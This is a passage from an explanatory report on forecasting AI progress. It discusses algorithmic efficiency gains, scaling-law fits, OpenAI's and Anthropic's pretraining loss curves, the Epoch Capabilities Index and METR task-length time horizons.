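| Everything else they included | 2.6× | No |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total, counted in orders of magnitude. Developers can't repeat the second change. Until 2022, they had followed advice from a 2020 paper led by Kaplan, which resulted in models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes describes the change as the correction of a mistake.

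If these findings hold, part of what analysts have measured as A is an effect of C. If a method's advantage over older methods doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and training runs grow fivefold a year, that advantage grows by 62% a year even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate nearly the same figure, 63%, for a sequence of modern Transformers measured against LSTMs. Measured against a plain Transformer, the same sequence has a constant twofold advantage, so its rate of progress is zero. A forecaster who extends the 63% into a decade of slower compute growth will overestimate effective compute.

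But the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Ho points out that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Over that distance, a small error in an exponent would change the multipliers a lot. The results also conflict with the earlier 2024 study, which looked for changes in exponents over time and found them negligible. That study may have missed a real effect, because its data came from many developers' models rather than controlled comparisons.

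Methods may also improve at a different rate in future than they have in the past. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which training compute sets a ceiling on the gain from methods. New ideas would then add nothing until developers had enough chips to use them. But the paper suggests that researchers may have favoured methods that work well at large scale because compute was growing so quickly. If the supply of chips were fixed, they might look for other methods.

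The size of this distortion depends on how often someone measures. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. With the first year's methods, the second model would have needed 10²⁶, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had tested the new methods at the old scale of 10²⁵, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Davidson considers the difference small, because compute grows only a few-fold between measurements. But compounded over ten years, annual gains of 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold differ by more than a factor of ten. Davidson urges companies to publish both calculations, which could settle the matter.

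### Better data

Changes in network design seem too modest to explain the highest estimates of yearly efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the missing gain came from better training data. Developers once used web pages almost unchanged, but now they filter and rewrite the text, pay experts to produce more, and have existing models generate examples of tasks a new model should learn. Millidge says he is arguing from experience and offers no detailed evidence. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which one carefully filtered dataset reportedly gave a tenfold gain, but most older web datasets were within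 a factor of three of one another.

The clearest large savings come from *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the output of a bigger one. According to Ho, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model and took only 3% as much compute to train. But someone had to train BERT first, so distillation helps companies that are catching up much more than it helps the company with the best model. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their sixfold estimate.

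Since A includes data, the source of past gains doesn't change their size, but it does affect how far to trust them. Developers can choose data that resembles popular tests, and scores may then rise faster than ability at real work. Ho thinks this justifies only a little more scepticism about estimates of fast progress, because models carry some of what they learn over to new tasks.

### Kaplan's claim that methods dominate

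When Kaplan disclosed the compute behind Anthropic's models, he also claimed that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article.

Outsiders can partly check the claim using the ability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ used less than five times as much compute. With unchanged methods, five times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to a model's ability. GPT-5 was 1.05 above GPT-4 in 2025, and any Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have been better than GPT-5. Compute can therefore explain only about a quarter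 of the improvement, or less than a third with the highest of the three values of *k*. Some of the rest comes from longer reasoning when answering, which training compute doesn't include. Even so, Kaplan is very probably right about these models.

The claim is less certain for the industry as a whole. If training compute has grown fivefold a year, methods contributed more than half of the growth in effective compute only if they improved more than fivefold a year. Their share would be 53% with Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate, 41% with a threefold gain, and 32% with Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1-fold estimate. However, Gundlach and colleagues' data end in 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning.

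The Claude models are also evidence against the strongest form of the argument about scale, which is that better methods help only in ever larger training runs. If that were true, Anthropic could hardly have advanced the frontier with runs at most five times the size of GPT-4's. Ho had already noticed that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

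But researchers also need compute beyond any single training run, because they find better methods by running experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year while its training runs stayed comparatively small. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method which helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test, so researchers short of compute might never discover it. A leading company's total compute may well stop growing before 2036, and nobody has yet seen how fast methods improve when that happens.

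### Ten years of better methods

Small differences in the yearly efficiency gain compound into large ones over a decade. A threefold gain each year multiplies efficiency by 59,000 in ten years, and a tenfold gain multiplies it by ten billion. These totals differ by 5.2 orders of magnitude, equal to more than seven years of growth in training compute at the present pace. The slowest and fastest paths for compute to 2036 considered earlier differed by only 2.1 orders of magnitude.

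The effect on a forecast is smaller than this suggests, because a forecaster who changes her estimate of A must also reinterpret the past. With compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute has risen by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year if methods improve threefold, and by 1.7 if they improve tenfold. Recent models are equally good in either case, so if she switches to the higher figure, she has to conclude that each order of magnitude added about 30% less ability than she had thought. As long as compute and methods keep improving at their present rates, the faster growth and the smaller gain per order of magnitude cancel out, and her forecast stays the same.

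They stop cancelling when growth in compute slows. The table shows how much of today's growth in effective compute, in orders of magnitude a year, would remain if training compute grew only through better chips. The last column assumes that the rate of progress in methods also halves, because it depends partly on compute.

| Yearly gain from methods | Gain over ten years | Growth remaining if only compute slows | Growth remaining if methods slow too |
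|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 1,700× | 49% | 33% |
| 3× | 59,000× | 55% | 35% |
| 6× | 60 million× | 64% | 38% |
| 10× | 10 billion× | 69% | 40% |

Raising the yearly gain from better methods from threefold to tenfold lifts the remaining growth from 55% to 69%. If methods slow along with compute, the remaining growth falls to between 35% and 40% at either rate. If a forecaster expects spending to level off around 2030, the forecast therefore depends more on whether methods would keep improving at the same rate without more compute than on whether that rate is threefold or tenfold a year.

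## What more compute buys in prediction error

Forecasters track effective compute because it lets them predict how far a model's loss will fall. The best-known formula for this comes from the 2022 study that corrected earlier advice about the best size for a model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to the results:

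L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of *tokens*, or word fragments, in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, and it is above zero because no one can always predict a writer's next word. A/N^α is the error added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error added by limited text. A and B set how large these two errors are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

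Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the model's size cuts the size error by 21%, and doubling the amount of text cuts the text error by 18%. More compute can shrink only these two errors, which together make up the *reducible loss*.

### How fast the reducible loss falls

A training run takes about 6 × N × D operations, or six for each parameter and token. On a fixed budget, a developer who wants a larger model must therefore train it on less text. Suppose she makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less text. The size error falls by about α per cent of its value, and the text error rises by about β per cent of its value. She has the best balance when the two changes cancel out:

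α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best balance, then, the two errors always have the same ratio to each other, and extra compute has to shrink both by the same factor. To divide both errors by some number r, the developer must multiply N by r^(1/α) and D by r^(1/β). Compute is proportional to N × D, so she needs r^(1/α + 1/β) times as much of it, which is the same as r^((α+β)/αβ). Solving for r shows that the reducible loss is proportional to

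C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.0952 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.15. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.49, roughly halving it. The developer would use the increase to train a model eight times as large on 12.5 times as much text.

Each further hundredfold increase in compute halves the remaining reducible loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.155 and a total loss of 1.85. The total falls to 1.77 at 10²⁷ operations and 1.73 at 10²⁹.

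In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted. They recovered the data from a figure in the original paper and found that the published curve fitted it badly. The original margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues then refitted the same formula.

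| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loss that no compute can remove (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss left after 100 times the compute | 49% | 44% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91× | 49× |
| Reducible loss at 10²⁵ operations | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| Fall in loss from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations | 0.079 | 0.053 |

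Under the corrected fit, halving the reducible loss takes only about half as much extra compute as under the original fit, but the irreducible loss is higher, so there is less loss to remove. The predicted drop in total loss from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations is a third smaller than under the original fit. Both fits describe the same experiments, all much smaller than today's training runs, so a forecaster who extends either curve by several orders of magnitude should expect errors at least as large as the difference between them.

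Such curves can still work well within a single company and training recipe. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured that loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI kept measuring loss this way but held the results private until November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The oldest was GPT-3.5, from 2022. Pachocki wanted AI companies to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress and to agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models better.

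The chart shows log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can also be used to store it in less space. Dividing the loss by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives the number of bits needed to store each token.

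| | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| Level at which models began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 1.10 |
| Pachocki's next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 0.98–1.01 |

OpenAI's most recent models have a loss below 0.8. Differences of a few hundredths matter because they apply to every token. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so GPT-4 gives a typical 100-token stretch of the code a probability about 3,000 (e⁸) times as high as GPT-3.5 did.

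Pachocki links ranges of loss to new abilities. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss reached about 0.76, and he puts the next range at 0.68 to 0.70. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries in the algorithms used to train AI could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

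The link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics comes only from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning over the same years. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect those improvements. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. A loss of 0.76 may have been enough for new mathematics only when combined with the reinforcement learning of 2026. If so, the loss at which an ability appears will change as the training that follows pretraining improves, and 0.68 to 0.70 is a rough guide at best.

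### The sudden fall in 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models began falling faster in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted it against the models' release dates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI included in its chart.

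At the slower rate of 0.022 a year, a developer would need 2.7 years to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's next range. At the faster rate of 0.156 a year, it would take less than five months.

Neither line is safe to extend to 2036, though. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in under five years, and a loss of zero would mean that the model predicted every token of unfamiliar code with complete certainty. The fall must slow before the loss reaches E, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. If E for OpenAI's code were 0.5 (an invented figure), the line would reach it in 20 months.

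The slower line also describes the years it covers poorly. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and the breakpoint, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss then barely changed for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. It began falling again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's record therefore looks more like a drop, a long plateau and another drop than a slow trend followed by a fast one.

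One explanation for the second drop is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining while its researchers went on finding better methods. Solving the problem, gw argues, let it apply two years of research at once and use computing power it had already built up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw treats catching up as the default explanation, without being sure it is true, and criticises the METR analysis for leaving it out.

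Other evidence fits this account fairly well. Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in early 2025. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, so OpenAI could probably have lowered its loss sooner by training larger models, but it focused on reasoning and reinforcement learning instead. If catching up explains the drop, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, and a forecaster shouldn't extend the 2026 rate.

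Training methods may also have begun to improve faster, perhaps because AI now does part of the research. That would be a reason to expect the faster fall in loss to last longer, at least until the loss approaches its floor. Don't Worry About the Vase leans towards this explanation and says the figures should make people more confident that progress is accelerating and will continue to do so. Catching up and faster research could both have happened, and a chart of loss by date cannot separate their effects.

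The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that some of the pattern might come from the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it has only a small amount of held-out code. Ord also pointed out that recent models train on more code than their predecessors, so they could get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against that worry. He measured the loss of 19 openly available models on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one kind of text usually did well on the others, and his main results hardly depended on which kind he used. But he tested other companies' models, and OpenAI may have increased the share of code in its training data more sharply than those companies did.

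OpenAI also changed its *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as before has the same total error divided among fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. An uncorrected change of this kind could have hidden some real progress during the plateau after GPT-4. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

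### The data that would settle it

The most useful missing figure is the compute behind each point. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training operations instead of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the curve that joins the older ones, more compute would explain the fall in loss. If they were clearly below that curve, better methods or data would explain part of it. OpenAI could also publish losses on text other than code, and report them per character to remove the effect of the tokenizer. The dates when pretraining ended would help too, since a company can hold back a finished model for months before release.

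Even with the compute figures, outsiders would need to estimate E, the floor on loss, for OpenAI's code. Code is much more repetitive than ordinary prose, and OpenAI's losses are already far below the floor of 1.69 in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, so that floor can't apply. The table shows how much effective compute a developer would need for each of two falls in loss, under three invented floors, if the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.154, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit.

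| Floor (E) | From GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6× | 3× |
| 0.5 | 19× | 8× |
| 0.6 | 74× | 42× |

If the floor on prediction error is 0.3, GPT-4's successors needed six times its effective compute to reach the level at which models began solving open mathematical problems. If the floor is 0.6, they needed 74 times as much as GPT-4. A higher floor also means that Pachocki's next range takes longer to reach. With compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so a developer would reduce prediction error from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months with the lowest floor and 16 months with the highest. OpenAI presumably has an estimate of the floor that outsiders lack.

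Two capabilities indexes, which each combine many tests into one score, show no break in trend where OpenAI's loss does, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item about a METR research note. METR's hypothesis is that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers, though it says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research reports. For now, the mismatch is a reason not to treat a sevenfold faster fall in loss as sevenfold faster progress.

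### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But The Rupture Brief explains that the two companies' values are on different scales, because each company tests its models on its own code. If Anthropic reported a loss of 0.76, that would not show that its model was as good as an OpenAI model with the same loss.

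Several things could make the numbers differ between equally good models. One company's code might be more repetitive, which would lower the floor on prediction error. The companies may use different tokenizers, so a token may be a longer piece of text at one company than at the other. A model may also have trained on code that happens to resemble its own company's test set.

A shared test would remove the first of these differences, and reporting loss per character would remove the second. Ivanov did both for open models, testing them all on the same texts and adjusting for their tokenizers. Differences in training data are harder to deal with. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran into this problem when they combined model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. A model has an advantage on test text that resembles its training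 data, so they couldn't fairly compare models trained on different datasets by their loss on one fixed text.

They used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead and accepted noisier results. At 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs 3.7 times as efficient. If data matters this much at larger scales, the difficulty also affects comparisons within one company. OpenAI has surely changed its training data since GPT-3.5, so its falling loss partly reflects how closely the newer data resembles its codebase.

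Companies would also have an incentive to distort the measure if they agreed to limits based on it. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing one, but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan raised the possibility of using independent testers and evaluators placed inside the companies. Meanwhile, a forecaster can use loss to compare a company's new models with its old ones, but can't combine OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves into a single industry trend.

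### From loss to abilities

The scaling law predicts only the loss L, an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of those tokens have little to do with whether a model can solve a hard problem. Suppose one token in every thousand marks the crucial step in a piece of reasoning, and a new model gives the right step a 50% chance where the old one gave it 1%. The new model might often solve a type of problem that the old one failed at, yet the average loss would fall by only 0.004. If the model instead became 99% sure, rather than 95% sure, of the other 999 tokens, such as closing brackets and repeated names, the loss would fall by 0.041, about ten times as much, though the model might gain no new ability.

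A developer can sometimes predict a model's test score in addition to its loss. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI used smaller models to accurately predict how often the finished model would solve a set of short programming problems. This worked because the smaller models could already solve some of the problems, so there was a trend to extend. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also describes a test on which the trend was misleading. Models had to judge whether a gamble had been wise given the odds, whatever the outcome. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them.

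There is no such trend for abilities that no existing model has, such as running a research programme without human direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). Pachocki matched a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics after it had appeared. His range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a harder test of the idea because he published it in advance.

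## Measuring how far models are from human performance

Because loss doesn't show what a model can do, forecasters also follow test scores. Any one benchmark is useful for only a few years, because it can't measure further progress once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into a single index. METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them.

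### An index without natural units

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It is a regularly updated version of the ability scale that Ho and colleagues used to estimate progress in training methods. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form, the index assumes that

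expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

The benchmarks need only some models in common. Suppose an old model and a middling one took an easy test, and the middling model and a new one took a hard test. The middling model links the two tests, so the formula can place all three models on one scale even though the old and new models never took the same test.

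The scores alone can't determine the units of that scale. If Epoch AI added 100 to every C and D, or doubled them all and halved every s, the formula would predict exactly the same scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Twenty points are the distance between those two models, and a model at 300 would not be twice as capable as GPT-5.

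Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected test scores. The same index gain can raise the expected score by different amounts, depending on the test's difficulty. With s set to 0.1 for illustration, a rise in the index from 130 to 150 lifts the expected score from 27% to 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140, but only from 5% to 27% on one of difficulty 160.

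No point on the index represents human performance. Researchers could give people the same tests, but some that people find trivial are hard for models, and vice versa, so a single value of C would describe people badly. A forecaster who extends the index to 2036 therefore can't tell whether the result is above or below human level.

### Task length as a yardstick

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it. The AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes.

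METR's staff start with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. They pay professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The staff then run each model six times on every task and check the runs for cheating. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they finish by fitting a logistic curve to each model's results:

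ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, a reflects the model's ability, and b sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). A model with a horizon of 27 hours and a b of 0.6 (invented for illustration and used in the examples below) would complete about 95% of one-hour tasks and 17% of tasks that take a person a working month of 167 hours.

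The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unaided. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also differs between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so rerunning a failed task will often produce another failure.

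METR also warns that its professionals start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, so a 27-hour task on METR's scale may take an experienced employee two working days.

### From 27 hours to a working year

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original data from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026), though growth had already sped up in 2024.

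To extend either trend, a forecaster counts the doublings between 27 hours and her target and multiplies by the doubling time:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 27)

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | 1.6 | 6 | 11 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
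| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 | 81 |

Even with a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would pass a working year in mid-2030 and a whole career in 2033. The doubling time would have to exceed 19 months to keep the horizon below a working year until the end of 2036. The choice between 3.6 and seven months therefore matters little for a ten-year forecast. Much more depends on whether the trend continues at all, and on whether a model that can do a year's worth of programming can also do nearly all other intellectual work.

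METR defends the exponential trend because, for models released up to March 2025, it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate where the curve would level off. That is a fair reason for not drawing one, but the lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence about the 2030s, when growth in training compute may have slowed.

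It is also unclear which row of the table a forecaster should use. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that the idea of task length makes sense beyond a few weeks. Each step of a one-hour debugging job depends on the one before, so several people can't share it. A month's project can be shared if someone writes a plan, and companies nearly always divide a project that would take one person years. METR reasons similarly when it defines a task, counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

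Cotra thinks agents that can reliably do 80 hours' work probably won't be able to complete projects of every size by splitting them into shorter tasks and having some agents manage the others. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody on the team needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. That is about 333 working hours, a task length models would reach in 13 months on the faster trend and 25 on the slower one. So for software at least, the useful threshold may be well below a working year.

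Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a statistical reason for caution about any threshold. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. They found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so a model needed far less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They add that difficulty might also rise unusually slowly or unusually quickly for tasks longer than today's. If Cotra is right that long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, difficulty should rise more slowly beyond a few weeks, and time horizons would then grow quickly. If long projects require something that short ones don't, such as remembering why the team made a decision four months ago,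 difficulty would rise more quickly and time horizons would take longer to double.

### How well METR can measure long tasks

The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, which matter most to a forecaster. In January 2026, METR's collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had successfully timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The results were therefore imprecise. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, models would take 13 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. METR later warned on its website that the old collection couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

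METR responded by writing longer and more varied tasks, which it used to produce its November figure of 27 hours. Cotra had predicted 24 hours in January but later abandoned that as too low. In March, she guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if METR could still measure it. The November figure is much closer to her January prediction, but the new tasks are harder and the figure covers only public models, so it doesn't settle whether her March guess was wrong.

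Errors in the human times affect the horizons themselves more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried and guessed times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another. At the current pace, that error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested. This would have made the recorded times for those tasks too short, and correcting it could change the doubling time too.

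Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on an arbitrary scale, much as Epoch AI does, and rescaled the results to fit METR's chart. The rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved estimates of the horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. Such inaccuracies matter little to a forecaster who only extends the trend, but more to one who needs to know when models will be able to do tasks that take a person a month of work.

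### How often a model must succeed

A 50% success rate is an odd threshold for human-level performance, because an employee who failed half of all assignments would soon lose the job. A stricter standard shortens the horizon considerably. On the logistic curve with a b of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours and a 99% horizon of eight minutes. The table applies each standard to tasks that take a working year, counting from November 2026.

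| Success rate | Horizon now | Reaches a working year at 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| 99% | 8 minutes | Early 2031 | Around the start of 2035 |

Requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50% delays the date by more than two years on the fast trend and by about four and a half on the slow one. This assumes that b stays the same and that the horizon grows equally fast at every success rate. METR expects the second assumption to hold, because its 50% and 80% trends are very similar. But it doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

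It would also be unfair to demand a 99% success rate from models if people don't achieve it. METR's professionals often fail, and METR leaves out their failures when it calculates a task's length. ErnestScribbler found that counting those failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Reliability on very easy tasks is simpler to test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

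Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times, without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the weakest of the 12 leading and cheaper models charted scored 19%.

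A single mistake can lower the strict score sharply. Suppose a model gives 24 answers to a family of questions and one is wrong. Its single-try accuracy is 96%. If an examiner picks at random four of the six answers to the question with the mistake, there is a two-in-three chance that the wrong answer is among them, so the family scores only 33%.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. These questions take people about a minute, and the best models still fail 2% to 4% of them, so the 99% horizon for this kind of perception must be shorter than a minute, compared with eight minutes in the software example.

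But people make mistakes too. Four people tried each original question, and individual answers were right 91% of the time, even after Kelly and colleagues removed the questions people most often got wrong. If someone made mistakes at that rate at random, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 21%, far below the best models' 86%. People's mistakes cluster on particular questions, so their true figure is surely higher. Kelly and colleagues didn't give the same person a question repeatedly, so nobody knows whether the best models are more or less consistent than people.

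The choice of questions also affects how far models appear to be from human performance. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a test panel had got it wrong, which makes models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. Most benchmarks have the opposite bias. Designers prefer tasks that current models can nearly do, because a test that every model fails can't be used to compare them, and scores on those tasks rise quickly soon after release. A forecast that extrapolates this rise is therefore based on abilities that were already about to improve.

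This objection applies to Epoch AI's index, which is made entirely of such benchmarks. It applies somewhat less to METR's measurements, because METR's tasks range in length from seconds to more than a day and it has used them on models going back to 2019. METR still can't include work that no program can score or that a contractor couldn't start without months of background.

### Programming tests and paid work

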